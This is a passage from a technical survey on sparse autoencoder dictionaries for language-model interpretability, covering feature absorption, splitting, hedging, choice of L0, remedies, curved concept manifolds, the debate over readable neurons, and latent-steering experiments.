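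To measure how often this happens, they defined an absorption rate:

1. Find the latent or latents that best detect the letter, using a sparse probe.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of those latents fires.
3. Estimate by ablation how much each active latent contributes to the correct answer, measured in logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities).
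4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and beats the next latent's effect by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly.

The similarity threshold is very low. About 12% of random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would pass it, so the test has to rely mostly on the ablation.

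Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of open ones and dictionaries for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more frequent in wider and sparser dictionaries, with no obvious pattern across layers. The measure probably underestimates the problem, since it doesn't count cases where the main latent fires too weakly or where several latents share the missing direction for a word. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer.

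*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses a test based on the probe direction and extends it from letters to families of concepts. The test counts a case as full absorption when the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. A separate score covers partial absorption. Such criteria don't depend on where the model uses the information, so they could also work in late layers, but they no longer provide evidence that the model uses it.

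Absorption is one reason the encoder can miss a feature. Another is interference from other features, as in the example with three directions in a plane. When interference is the cause, no other latent needs to carry the missing direction.

### Splitting

Splitting occurs when several specific latents divide up a general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the general category may be what affects the model's behaviour.

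The sparsity penalty can favour this for the same reason it favours absorption or a "blue square" latent: one active latent is penalised less than two. Suppose every punctuation mark activates a shared direction $P$ and one of three perpendicular directions $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$, all with value 1. The true dictionary has four latents, with two active at a time. Three latents pointing along $P + C_1$, $P + C_2$ and $P + C_3$ reconstruct the same activations with one active at a time. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $P$ and 0.5 with each of the other two latents. A cluster of similar directions with related descriptions is therefore a warning sign.

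Chanin and colleagues test for splitting by adding one latent at a time to a sparse probe and counting a split when F1 rises by more than 0.03. In layer 0 of Gemma, one latent fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". A probe that uses both detects the letter much better than a probe that uses either alone. For the letter N, adding a second latent hardly improves the probe.

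They don't think such a split is necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to find and some tasks need the distinction. That seems right, but it would be a mistake to treat one of the two as the model's only feature for the letter, or to conclude from the lack of a general latent that the model has no general feature.

A strong sparsity penalty can have the opposite effect and replace specific latents with one general latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give a formula for when this becomes cheaper. Suppose $k$ related features are active together, and each consists of a shared direction plus a perpendicular part of its own with size $\alpha$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. One shared latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is cheaper when

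$$\lambda > \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

For two active features with $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is at $\lambda = 0.5$. The formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings tested. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones.

### Hedging in a dictionary that is too narrow

Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports a different fault that gets worse in narrower ones. If two related features have to share one latent, the reconstruction error is lowest when the latent mixes them.

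Take A and B again, but with only one latent, which uses the same direction $w$ to read and to write. If $w = A$, the latent reconstructs A perfectly and misses B whenever it occurs, for an average squared error of 0.02. The best direction is the one that captures the most squared length, which means maximising

$$0.08\,(w^{T}A)^2 + 0.02\,(w^{T}A + w^{T}B)^2$$

The solution is $w \approx 0.97A + 0.23B$, with an error of 0.0153. A dictionary that has learned A correctly has about 30% more error than this one, which mixes some of B into A.

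Chanin and colleagues saw this in a trained autoencoder. They used two features in 50 dimensions with the same structure, and B was present a fifth of the time that A was. The single latent was about a quarter as similar to B as it was to A, which matches the calculation. Raising the L1 penalty didn't help. B never occurs without A, so including some of B in the latent doesn't make it fire more often.

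Hedging can also occur when features are correlated but not hierarchical. When B could occur alone but was more likely alongside A, the autoencoder's single latent mixed the two at a low L1 penalty but not at a high one. When B was less likely alongside A, the latent included a negative amount of B, and a higher penalty didn't change this. The latent learned A correctly when the features were independent, and an autoencoder with two latents learned both features correctly even when they were correlated.

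To detect hedging in a real dictionary, Chanin and colleagues add 64 latents and continue training, while also training an unextended copy on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, they should give up the parts of their directions that the new latents now cover. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two copies in old decoder direction $i$. The hedging degree is the average over the $L$ old latents of how much of $\delta_i$ lies in the space spanned by the new latents, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions:

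$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{new}})\rVert - \lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{random}})\rVert\Big)$$

The measure uses the decoder because absorption changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder. In the merged dictionary, for example, the first latent's decoder direction is still exactly $A$.

On Gemma-2-2B, they tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but even the widest dictionaries had some. When they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, it came to fire on links to CSS files (style sheets for web pages). The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. Plausibly, this more general latent had included part of the CSS direction because the dictionary had no separate latent for it.

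### Mixing caused by the wrong L0

Even a dictionary with enough latents can mix features if too few latents may fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two active at once. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder recovered all five. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with L0 set to 1.8. The latents for those four features each picked up some of the fifth.

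The limit sometimes keeps the fifth feature's latent from firing. The other four latents can then make up part of the loss by including a little of the fifth feature, which tends to occur with their own. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the four latents included a negative amount of the fifth feature. The researchers suggest that in a language model this could give a latent for French poetry a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

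In a larger test, they planted 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active. An autoencoder with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary at the same L0 had 4.88. The standard practice of comparing dictionaries by reconstruction at equal L0 can therefore favour a wrong dictionary over the correct one when the L0 is too low.

Setting L0 too high also led to mixed features, but did less damage. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. This may help explain why recovery on SynthSAEBench was better at an L0 well above the true value than at one below it. An autoencoder whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and moved up never fully recovered.

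The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions should overlap more. For a dictionary with $h$ latents, they average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(w_i, w_j) \rvert$$

In the artificial data, the overlap was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best just above that point. Many open dictionaries have an L0 below 100, which the researchers consider too low.

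The evidence for an L0 of 200 is decent but not conclusive. The overlap had a clear minimum for Llama but was nearly flat over a wide range in layer 5 of Gemma. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. *A is for Absorption* suggests lower values, since the cleanest first-letter latents in Gemma Scope came from SAEs with an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in early layers and 50 to 100 in later ones. The paper cautions against treating these figures as optimal, because the best L0 varied by letter. As on SynthSAEBench, latents at low L0 were precise but likely to miss cases, while those at high L0 missed fewer cases but were less precise.

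There may be no single correct L0. In the BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others not often enough. JumpReLU coped better with a high L0, possibly because it has a separate threshold for each latent. On the artificial data, its L0 also tended to stay near the true value over a wide range of penalties.

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) describes another way to choose L0, called top-AFA, which sets the number of active latents separately for each input. If the active directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared length of the activation equals the sum of the squared latent values. Top-AFA therefore selects as many latents as it needs to make the two match. This removes the need to fix L0 in advance but depends on the active directions being nearly perpendicular.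 According to *Sparse but Wrong*, it also seems to produce a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical.

### Remedies and their costs

Matryoshka training works against absorption because the early latents have to reconstruct activations without the later ones. Suppose the first level of a Matryoshka autoencoder has a single latent for A and B. If that latent does not fire when B is present, as in the merged dictionary, the first level reconstructs neither feature in 2% of cases, for an average error of 0.04. If it fires on every A, the average error is 0.02. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a standard autoencoder absorbed the general features in an artificial hierarchy, while the Matryoshka version did not.

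But the first level's error is even lower, at 0.0153, if the latent hedges. Each early level acts as a narrow dictionary, so Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging. Absorption adds a negative amount of B to A's encoder row and hedging adds a positive amount, so *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the early levels less weight in the loss to make the two effects partly cancel.

In an artificial hierarchy with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, with five levels and ten seeds per setting, the best compromise gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved sparse probing and reduced splitting compared with both standard and ordinary Matryoshka training, and absorption stayed low. No single weight suits every feature, so both faults remain to some degree.

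Matryoshka training also takes about 50% more computation than standard training, according to *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own method instead penalises latents for pointing in similar directions. It divides the latents into random groups and finds each latent's highest cosine similarity to another in its group. The penalty is the mean square of these values. With A and B, the true dictionary would have a penalty of 0 and the merged one a penalty of 0.5.

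In tests on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% compared with traditional autoencoders. It also reduced composition, the kind of merging in the "blue square" example, by 15%. It explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK and 2% more than Matryoshka. It had a reported 6% gain on Spurious Correlation Removal, but the audit of SAEBench advises against using that measure.

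The average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than for BatchTopK. That is weaker evidence than the fall in absorption, because the penalty reduces this similarity directly. For the same reason, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is a poor guide to L0 for a dictionary trained this way. A model's own features may overlap, in which case pushing the latents apart would move them away from the correct directions.

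*MetaSAEs* (2026) uses a more selective penalty. It trains a meta-SAE, like the one Leask and colleagues used, alongside the main autoencoder and penalises latents that the meta-SAE can rebuild from a few shared parts. Two latents can point in similar directions without being penalised if neither breaks down easily into such parts.

Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, penalises pairs of latents with similar directions based on how they divide their activity over a whole batch. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared values, then adds the two results. In 1,000 activations from the two-feature example, the true dictionary gives $\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{20} \approx 14.5$ and the merged one gives $\sqrt{80} + \sqrt{40} \approx 15.3$, so this sum is lower for the true dictionary, whereas L1 was lower for the merged one. C²R multiplies the sum by the squared similarity of the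 two directions, so perpendicular latents add no penalty.

On Gemma-2-2B, C²R had less absorption and splitting than BatchTopK or OrtSAE, and its reconstruction was no worse. Matryoshka had the least of both faults, but it was the only method in the comparison that made the model's predictions noticeably worse. The mathematical guarantee for C²R depends on a condition that 88.1% of the absorption pairs in Jin and colleagues' dictionaries met. They acknowledge that the C²R penalty could also suppress distinct features whose directions overlap.

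A dictionary can have a low absorption rate and still be poor. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty without restricting it to similar latents, absorption fell sharply, but reconstruction became much worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* leaves absorption out of its audit because it is a measure of one specific failure rather than general quality. Researchers who claim that a remedy works should therefore report reconstruction and hedging alongside absorption.

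### A checklist for a suspicious dictionary

Checking L0 first is best, because a low L0 can mix features throughout the dictionary and make the other tests hard to interpret. Hedging and a low L0 can look the same in a single latent, because both put part of a related feature into it. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the number of latents at a fixed L0, then changing L0 with the number of latents fixed.

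| Symptom | Likely fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Latents overlap much more than in a dictionary with a higher L0 | L0 too low | Train at several higher values and compare $c_{\text{dec}}$ and sparse probing |
| Many latents detect their concept but also fire on much else | L0 too high | Train at lower values and check whether precision improves without a large loss of recall |
| A latent with a clear meaning misses obvious examples, and a more specific latent fires on them | Absorption | Find examples that a linear probe gets right and the latent misses, then ablate the specific latent with and without its component along the probe direction |
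| Several latents with similar directions each cover part of one concept | Splitting | Add latents to a sparse probe one at a time and look for a rise in F1 of more than 0.03 |
| A latent both reads and writes part of a related concept that has no latent of its own | Hedging | Add latents, continue training alongside an unextended copy, and check whether the old decoder directions lose what the new ones cover |

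## Considering structures other than a sparse sum of directions

The tests so far mostly rest on the assumption that a model's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and check whether an autoencoder has found the right ones. But an autoencoder trained on activations with a quite different structure will also return a dictionary, which may score well.

### A circle that looks like a list of features

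Suppose a model represents hue as a point on a circle, $x = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with all angles $\theta$ equally common. Hue is a single variable, but this representation needs two dimensions, and no direction in the plane is special.

Now train a TopK autoencoder on these activations, with $N$ latents and one active at a time. The best it can do is to space its decoder directions evenly around the circle, so that each latent covers an arc of $360/N$ degrees. An activation at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest direction has a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$, and the average over an arc is

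$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N}$$

The activations have a variance of 1, so the explained variance is 1 minus this error:

| Latents | Arc covered by each | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.818 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.950 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.987 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.997 |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. Someone who saw only these scores and the latents that fire on "red" or "orange" would probably conclude that the model has a separate feature for each colour.

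Three latents can reconstruct the circle exactly if two can be active at a time. With their directions 120 degrees apart, every point on the circle lies between two of them and is a positive combination of those two. But the same three directions would reconstruct a disc or a square just as well, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the points form a circle either.

The sparsity penalty is lower for the finer tiling. Four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, reconstruct the circle exactly with two active and an average L1 norm of $4/\pi \approx 1.27$. With the 32 latents in the table, only one is active at a time and the L1 norm is just below 1. If the dictionary has spare latents, training will tend to use them for narrower arcs.

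Retraining with another seed may not reveal a circle. The latents for Gerasimov and colleagues' planted plane were unstable, but latents for a circle can appear stable. If two runs each place eight evenly spaced latents around the circle, but at different angles, each latent will still be within 22.5 degrees of one in the other run. The two will have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, well above the usual threshold for a match.

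Curved surfaces with more dimensions need many more latents. The error from tiling an $m$-dimensional surface with $N$ latents falls roughly as $N^{-2/m}$. The term $n^{-0.22}$ in Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4 is about what tiling a nine-dimensional surface would give. But the scaling curve alone can't distinguish such a surface from separate features, which would give the same curve if the $i$-th most important feature contributed variance in proportion to $i^{-1.22}$ and the dictionary learned the most important features first.

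Researchers call these smooth shapes manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem. Goodfire, the AI interpretability company where the work was based, also published a less technical account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* It answers "Yes—but it's complicated" to the question of whether straight lines can capture curved geometry, and compares latents to the blind men in the proverb who each touch a different part of an elephant.

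The circle example shows why both parts of that answer are reasonable. Together, the eight latents span the right plane and keep 95% of the variance, but no single latent, however well labelled, shows that the colours form a ring.

### Rings for days and months

The best-known curved features in language models represent days of the week and months of the year. Joshua Engels and colleagues found them in 2024 using sparse autoencoders, in work separate from their paper on reconstruction error. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In the plot for the weekday group, the days formed a ring in calendar order.

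Such a plot can distinguish several structures that give similar scores. A ring suggests a circular variable. Points along separate rays from the origin probably mean that the group contains mutually exclusive features that vary in strength. A filled patch suggests two or more variables that change independently.

The cosine similarities between latents are another clue. On an evenly spaced ring of seven days, each day has a similarity of 0.62 with the days before and after it, −0.22 with those two days away, and −0.90 with those three days away. By contrast, the three split latents for punctuation marks in the previous section were all equally similar to each other.

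A ring also makes some computations simple. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, the notes to a podcast interview with Lee Sharkey, explains that rotating the plane can turn any day into the next. Moving forward one day is a rotation of about 51 degrees, and doing it twice gives the day after next. Someone with seven latents labeled "Monday" to "Sunday" has an accurate list of the days but would have to rediscover the rotation that relates them.

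A ring can still appear when the model represents no circular variable. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, five unrelated features formed a pentagon because that arrangement reduced interference. The order of the days or months around the ring is much better evidence. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are $6!/2 = 360$ ways to arrange seven days on a ring and $11!/2 \approx 20$ million ways to arrange twelve months, so the calendar order is very unlikely to arise by chance. It could arise from the text, though, if neighbouring days or months tend to occur in similar sentences. Engels and colleagues therefore also changed the position on the ring inside the model, and this changed the model's answers to questions about which day comes a given number of days later.

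Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists many other examples, such as smooth curves for years in history and for a character's position in a line of text, and surfaces for colours arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. It calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". That seems fair for these concepts, but many of them have an obvious order or geometry of their own. The list doesn't show how much of a model's activity is curved, or whether an idea such as "legal language" has any comparable shape.

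A researcher can build groups of latents into the autoencoder instead of grouping them after training. Suppose each group has two directions with values $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the penalty for using the group is $\sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$. On a circle of radius 1, the penalty is 1 at every angle, so dividing the circle into arcs no longer lowers it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, discusses a method that recovers subspaces rather than single directions. In a vision model, the resulting feature for a rabbit has a few dimensions, with the ears in one part of that space and the face in another.

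But researchers have to decide how large the groups may be. Groups of two suit a ring, but they waste a dimension on a feature that needs only one and are too small for a surface of colours that spans three dimensions.

### What each variant assumes

Designing any ordinary autoencoder involves a similar choice, usually an implicit one. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each variant imposes assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these assumptions determine which concepts the autoencoder can detect.

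One assumption comes from the threshold of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, which makes the latent fire everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents temperature along one direction, with cold at 1, warm at 2 and hot at 3. A latent that reads this direction can fire for hot alone or for warm and hot, and one that reads the opposite direction can fire for cold alone or for cold and warm. No latent can fire for warm alone, whatever its threshold, even if warm has a special role in the model.

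In a TopK autoencoder without encoder biases, doubling the activation doubles every latent's pre-activation and leaves their order unchanged, so which latents are active depends only on the activation's direction. In this example, cold, warm and hot have the same direction, so they would activate the same latents at different strengths.

Sparse autoencoders also make an assumption about how many dimensions a concept needs. TopK has a fixed L0, so it allows as many latents for a yes-or-no variable as for a point on a five-dimensional surface, whereas BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number of active latents vary between inputs.

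Hindupur and colleagues trained autoencoders on synthetic data with known structure and found that they failed to recover concepts that violated the assumptions built into their designs. They then designed a variant that selects latents by how close an activation is to a learned point, so a latent could fire for "warm" alone. This variant instead assumes that concepts occupy compact regions, and it will presumably find such regions even in a smooth continuum.

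Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that designers should account for the geometry of concepts. Their finding also means that a missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept until someone has tried SAEs with other assumptions.

### Cammarata's case for reading the neurons

Curved features suggest that sparse sums are too simple a description of a model. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who is also at Goodfire, argued that the usual reason for training dictionaries was mistaken. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he claims that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons and mostly don't need superposition to explain them.

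Cammarata himself helped publish one of those examples, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

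He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones. This is a good test of superposition, which predicts more arbitrary mixing when space is short, but it covers only one family of image models.

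Cammarata's main explanation for the remaining mixtures is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows related branches during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might well think its inputs were unrelated.

His main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. They count neuron *poles* instead of neurons. In many recent models, the activation of an MLP neuron is a product of two readings,

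$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^{T}x)\,(u^{T}x)$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and the neuron adds $a$ times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Since $a$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative, each neuron has two poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

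Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a second figure, for the older GPT-2 XL. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. He now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. Since the network is the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard, not from modern models being easier to read.

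### How much the figures show

Much of the argument comes from the standard used. Cammarata says the share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Bricken and colleagues took weak activations into account when they gave neurons much lower grades. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore warns in his newsletter, thezvi, that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, although he considers the essay an important contribution.

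Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the figure, because a neuron with unrelated jobs at its two ends counts as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have a single job, independently of each other, then both poles have a single job each in only 81% of neurons.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His objection is hard to settle by argument, because almost any two things have something in common if the description is abstract enough. It would help to add a random control, in which a judge sees either two groups of inputs from one neuron or one group from each of two unrelated neurons, and writes a single description that predicts new inputs. If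 the judge did equally well on both, saying that a neuron has "one main job" would mean very little.

Nanda also worries that explanations of single neurons may be incomplete, according to Hindustan Times. A neuron for pointed objects could have a very different role when it fires together with another neuron, and explaining what it does on its own wouldn't rule this out. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

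*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, partly answers this with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Weak activations therefore matter much less than one would expect from their number, which supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong ones.

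A 2.9% rise in loss isn't negligible, though. With the scaling exponent used earlier for loss recovered, it is equivalent to dividing the training compute by $1.029^{20} \approx 1.8$. Many neurons also remain. In a layer with 10,000 active candidates, for example, 7.8% would be 780 neurons, far more than the usual L0 of a dictionary.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. From these descriptions, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron fires in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, a weakness shared with SAEBench's interpretability test. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues accept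 that some really are polysemantic.

These results, like those for dictionaries, depend on the text used in the tests. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. People would most want an explanation to hold on unusual inputs like these.

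Two other papers support the idea that neurons are usable, and neither relies on Cammarata's standard. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder latents, and use neurons to trace how a model produces its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron outputs rather than what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the token "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, though the two inputs are largely unrelated.

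Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This suggests that some neurons look polysemantic only because researchers describe them by their inputs, but it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning.

### What this means for dictionaries

If most MLP neurons are readable, there is less reason to train a dictionary on MLP activations. Such a dictionary should at least beat the neurons themselves. To test this, a researcher can keep only the $k$ most active neurons on each token, then keep only $k$ latents instead, and compare how well the model predicts text in each case. The researcher can also compare how well descriptions of the neurons and of the latents predict their activity. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary was much more readable than the neurons, but they used a one-layer model and older tools.

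Many dictionaries describe the residual stream, however, and it has no neurons to read. A neuron is a natural unit because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The residual stream has no such function. If $R$ is any rotation and $W$ is a matrix that reads from the stream, then

$$Wx = (WR^{T})(Rx)$$

If we ignore the details of how the model rescales activations, we could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same outputs. So there is no particular reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to be meaningful.

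GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and 307,200 neurons write to it, or 192 for each dimension. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the neurons' output directions would have to overlap.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a similar division, with compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that compression everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than compression saved, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. She also points out that a method for splitting a network's weights into components finds fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. Her claim is a prediction, not a measurement of superposition, and she limits it to well-trained networks near their full capacity.

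Readable neurons might nevertheless help with the residual stream. Just after layer $L$, its activation is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l \le L} \text{attention}_l + \sum_{l \le L}\sum_i a_{l,i}\,w_{l,i}$$

where $x_0$ is the token's embedding and $w_{l,i}$ is the output vector of neuron $i$ in layer $l$. (Constant bias terms are left out.) The last term is already a sum of fixed directions with known values, and nobody has to train an autoencoder to find it. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers makes this sum more useful than it would otherwise be.

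But the sum has a term for every neuron in every earlier layer, and it doesn't explain what attention contributes. Attention copies information between positions, so a variable that a neuron computed at one token may reach another token even if no neuron fired there. A dictionary can still help find a short description of the total. Balsam also expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a model, with neurons for the MLPs and something based on subspaces for the residual stream.

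### Interpreting a failed dictionary

A dictionary fails if, for example, it reconstructs badly at any reasonable L0, or has no latent for a variable that a linear probe reads easily. Such a failure may come from wrong settings or from training that stopped at a poor solution, so it doesn't by itself show that the model stores something other than sparse sums of directions.

On planted data, comparing the training losses of the learned and true dictionaries can separate these causes, provided both are computed with the same settings and the best available codes for each dictionary. If the true dictionary has the lower loss, the optimiser failed to find a better solution. If the learned dictionary has the lower loss, the problem is in the objective, and better optimisation won't help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's autoencoder with too low an L0 is an example of this second case.

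With a real model, the true dictionary isn't available for this comparison, but researchers can compare against other solutions. They can train from several seeds, train for longer, and start one run from a dictionary built by another method. If any of these runs reaches a clearly lower loss and the failure disappears, the original optimisation caused it. Researchers can also freeze the decoder and replace the encoder with a search for the best codes. If the missing latent then fires on the right inputs, the dictionary already contained the direction and the encoder failed to detect it.

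If the runs all end at about the same loss, the next possible cause to check is the settings, by changing the L0, the number of latents, the training text and the type of autoencoder one at a time. For example, TopK succeeded in Korznikov and colleagues' first planted experiment, so the data's structure can't be the reason BatchTopK and JumpReLU failed there.

A failure that persists through all these checks is some evidence of a different structure, but only by elimination, since there is always another setting that might fix it. To strengthen the evidence, researchers can train the same autoencoder on two sets of synthetic data with known structure, one a matched set of sparse sums and the other with a few rings or surfaces added. If the real dictionary's failure appears only in the second set, curved features become a more plausible explanation.

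The alternative then has to predict something more accurately than the dictionary does. For the colours, the decoder directions of 32 latents in a model with 2,304 dimensions require 73,728 numbers and leave an error of 0.3%, while a plane requires 4,608 numbers and leaves no error. If new activations also lie on a ring in that plane, with the hues in order, the circle is the better description, even though the dictionary didn't fail on any of the usual scores.

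## Testing whether the model uses the features

An activation can contain information that the model does not use. For example, a language model processing a letter may carry the sender's postcode through all its layers because nothing removes it. A linear probe could decode the postcode, and a latent could fire on it, even if the postcode does not affect what the model writes next. Testing whether the model uses a feature therefore requires an intervention.

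### Intervening on a latent

The usual experiment changes one latent and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the formulas, which follow Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. With a random control added, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a prompt, record the activation $x$, and compute the latents $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
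2. Save the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Set latent $i$ to a new value $\alpha$. Zero ablates it, and a high value steers the model towards whatever the latent represents.
4. Decode the changed latents, add $e$ back, and let the later layers continue from the result.
5. Measure the change in an output chosen in advance, such as the difference in logits between two answers.
6. Repeat the experiment with a random direction in place of the latent's decoder direction, moving the activation by the same distance.

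Without the saved error, the experiment would also measure the damage done by an imperfect reconstruction. With it, everything cancels except the change to the one latent, and the new activation is

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_i)\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. The encoder affects only the size of the step. If the latent is inactive on a prompt, ablating it there does nothing, so an ablation test needs prompts on which it fires.

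A random direction is an easy control to beat. For a small step of fixed size, the output changes in proportion to the cosine similarity between the step and the gradient of the output. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02, so a direction with a similarity of just 0.1 would have nearly five times the typical random effect. Beating this control shows that a direction isn't arbitrary, but many wrong directions would beat it too. Other latents from the same dictionary are a harder control, as is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

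### What an effect proves

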